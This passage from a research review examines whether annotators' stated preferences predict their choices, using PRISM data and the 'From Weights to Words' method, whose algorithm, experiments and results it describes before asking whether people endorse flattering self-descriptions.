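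Participants' written requests for shorter or longer answers were more informative about the weight they gave to length than their relative priorities among the seven general qualities, which did not detectably predict that weight. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight. By extrapolation, someone who asked for shorter answers every time would give length about 6 points less weight, roughly enough to cancel the average preference for longer answers. The association was weaker but still clear when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations. A developer who wants to check a principle about length should therefore ask annotators about length rather than helpfulness.

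Participants' stated priorities and requests about length did little to help predict their choices. A model trained on other participants' ratings ordered 65.8% of new pairs correctly. Adding a participant's stated priorities brought no detectable improvement, and adding their requests about length raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. A better general model with no personal information raised it by 1.11 points.

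This does not show that people's statements were false. Almost everyone said that factuality and helpfulness mattered, so these statements did little to distinguish participants, and a typical participant had only six conversations. People's own past ratings hardly helped either. *PRISM-X* (Chen et al., 2026), which brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years, found only marginal gains from training on an individual's preference data.

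### From weights to words

The method that Wojtowicz and colleagues propose in *From Weights to Words* lets people correct an algorithm's account of their preferences while they are still making choices. It works as follows:

1. **Reasons:** a language model reads 100 pairs of options, such as two films, and lists five reasons why someone might choose each. It does not see anyone's actual choices.
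2. **Dimensions:** the model condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "emotional depth", and describes the low and high end of each.
3. **Scores:** the model compares options on each dimension, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns its verdicts into scores.
4. **Directions:** a regression finds the direction in the embedding space that best predicts each dimension's scores.
5. **Statements:** after each choice, the person sees three statements about herself, such as "You aren't into action intensity". In one version she keeps or removes each statement, and in another she can move it along a five-level scale from "prefer to skip" to "love".

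The algorithm then estimates the person's weights on the dimensions by combining her choices with her edits:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; -\sum_{t} \log \sigma(u_t^{\top}\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar{\theta}\rVert^2$$

Here θ is the list of weights, and *u*ₜ is the difference between the chosen and rejected options on each dimension in choice *t*. The first term fits the weights to the choices, as in an ordinary reward model, and the second keeps them small. The third pulls them towards θ̄, the weights implied by the person's edits, and μ sets how much those edits count.

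Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and one with 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers predicted each choice from the other 19. In the choices-only group, they compared the named dimensions with an equal number of random directions. In the other two groups, they compared the named dimensions with and without the person's edits. Participants in those groups also saw two summaries of their preferences, one that used their edits and one that didn't, and said which they preferred. A positive number in the table means they preferred the summary that used the edits.

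| Group | Dilemmas: accuracy (points) | Dilemmas: preference for summary | Films: accuracy (points) | Films: preference for summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | +8.1 | – | +6.8 | – |
| Keep or remove statements | +4.5 | +0.47 | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Change statements on a scale | +2.3 | +0.64 | +2.6 | +1.37 |

All the differences except the −0.7 are statistically significant. The paper reports average ratings for the summaries, not the share of people who endorsed them. Participants in both editing groups also rated the edited model's predictions as more accurate.

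The first row is good evidence that a language model can, without seeing people's choices, name dimensions that matter to them. The named dimensions predicted choices better than random directions did, which is easy, but they also did at least as well as the ten directions along which the options varied most.

There is much less evidence for language models' chat answers. The 15 named dimensions, which include "conciseness", "structure" and "sustainability", were based on only 50 answers, and no participants tested them. They captured about 6% of the variance in how the answers differ in the embedding space, compared with 14% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines. These percentages measure differences between options, not people's preferences, so people could still base many choices on a dimension that captures little variance.

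### Whether better predictions rule out flattery

People may endorse a description such as "You prioritize moral integrity" because it flatters them, whether or not it is true. Participants also judged summaries they had helped write, and may have preferred them for that reason.

In the film experiment, people who kept or removed statements clearly preferred the edited summary although their edits did not improve predictions, so endorsement does not guarantee accuracy. The table understates this problem because Wojtowicz and colleagues tuned the settings behind its accuracy figures after the experiment. At the settings that produced the summaries people saw, the edits raised accuracy by 1.8 and 1.1 points for dilemmas and by 0.1 and 0.5 points for films, and only the 1.8-point gain was statistically significant. So in three of the four editing groups, people preferred summaries from a model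 that was not detectably better at predicting their choices.

With tuned settings, the edits improved predictions in three of the four groups. This is better evidence than endorsement, because flattery alone should not improve predictions, but the improvement could have other causes.

The edits may have helped even when people did not think about them. Each statement is based on the option the person has just chosen, so if she approved every statement without reading any, θ̄ would summarise how her chosen options differed from the rejected ones. Estimating ten weights from 19 choices is unstable, and pulling the estimate towards such a summary could improve predictions by itself. One film group showed no gain, which suggests that this does not happen automatically. A direct test would compare people's real edits with automatic approval of every statement. It would have to exclude edits made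 on the choice being predicted, since they partly reveal that choice.

Self-flattering claims could also improve predictions if everyone makes the same ones. Suppose nearly all participants claim to value moral integrity, and most people do tend to choose the option with more of it. The claim would then help predict the average participant's choices, even if she had no particular insight into herself. Researchers could test this by predicting each participant's choices from someone else's edits. Chen and colleagues ran a similar check on PRISM, reassigning stated priorities between participants 1,000 times. With the single-feature measures, people's own priorities did not fit their ratings reliably better than other people's priorities did.

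Finally, a statement can accurately describe an annotator's choices without describing her values. She may know that long answers impress her and wish they didn't, yet keep the statement "You like long answers" and so improve the predictions. On the editing screen, she judges only whether the statement describes her choices. Researchers could also ask whether she wants an assistant to follow it as a rule, after showing her pairs in which the rule favours a long answer with a mistake over a short, correct one.
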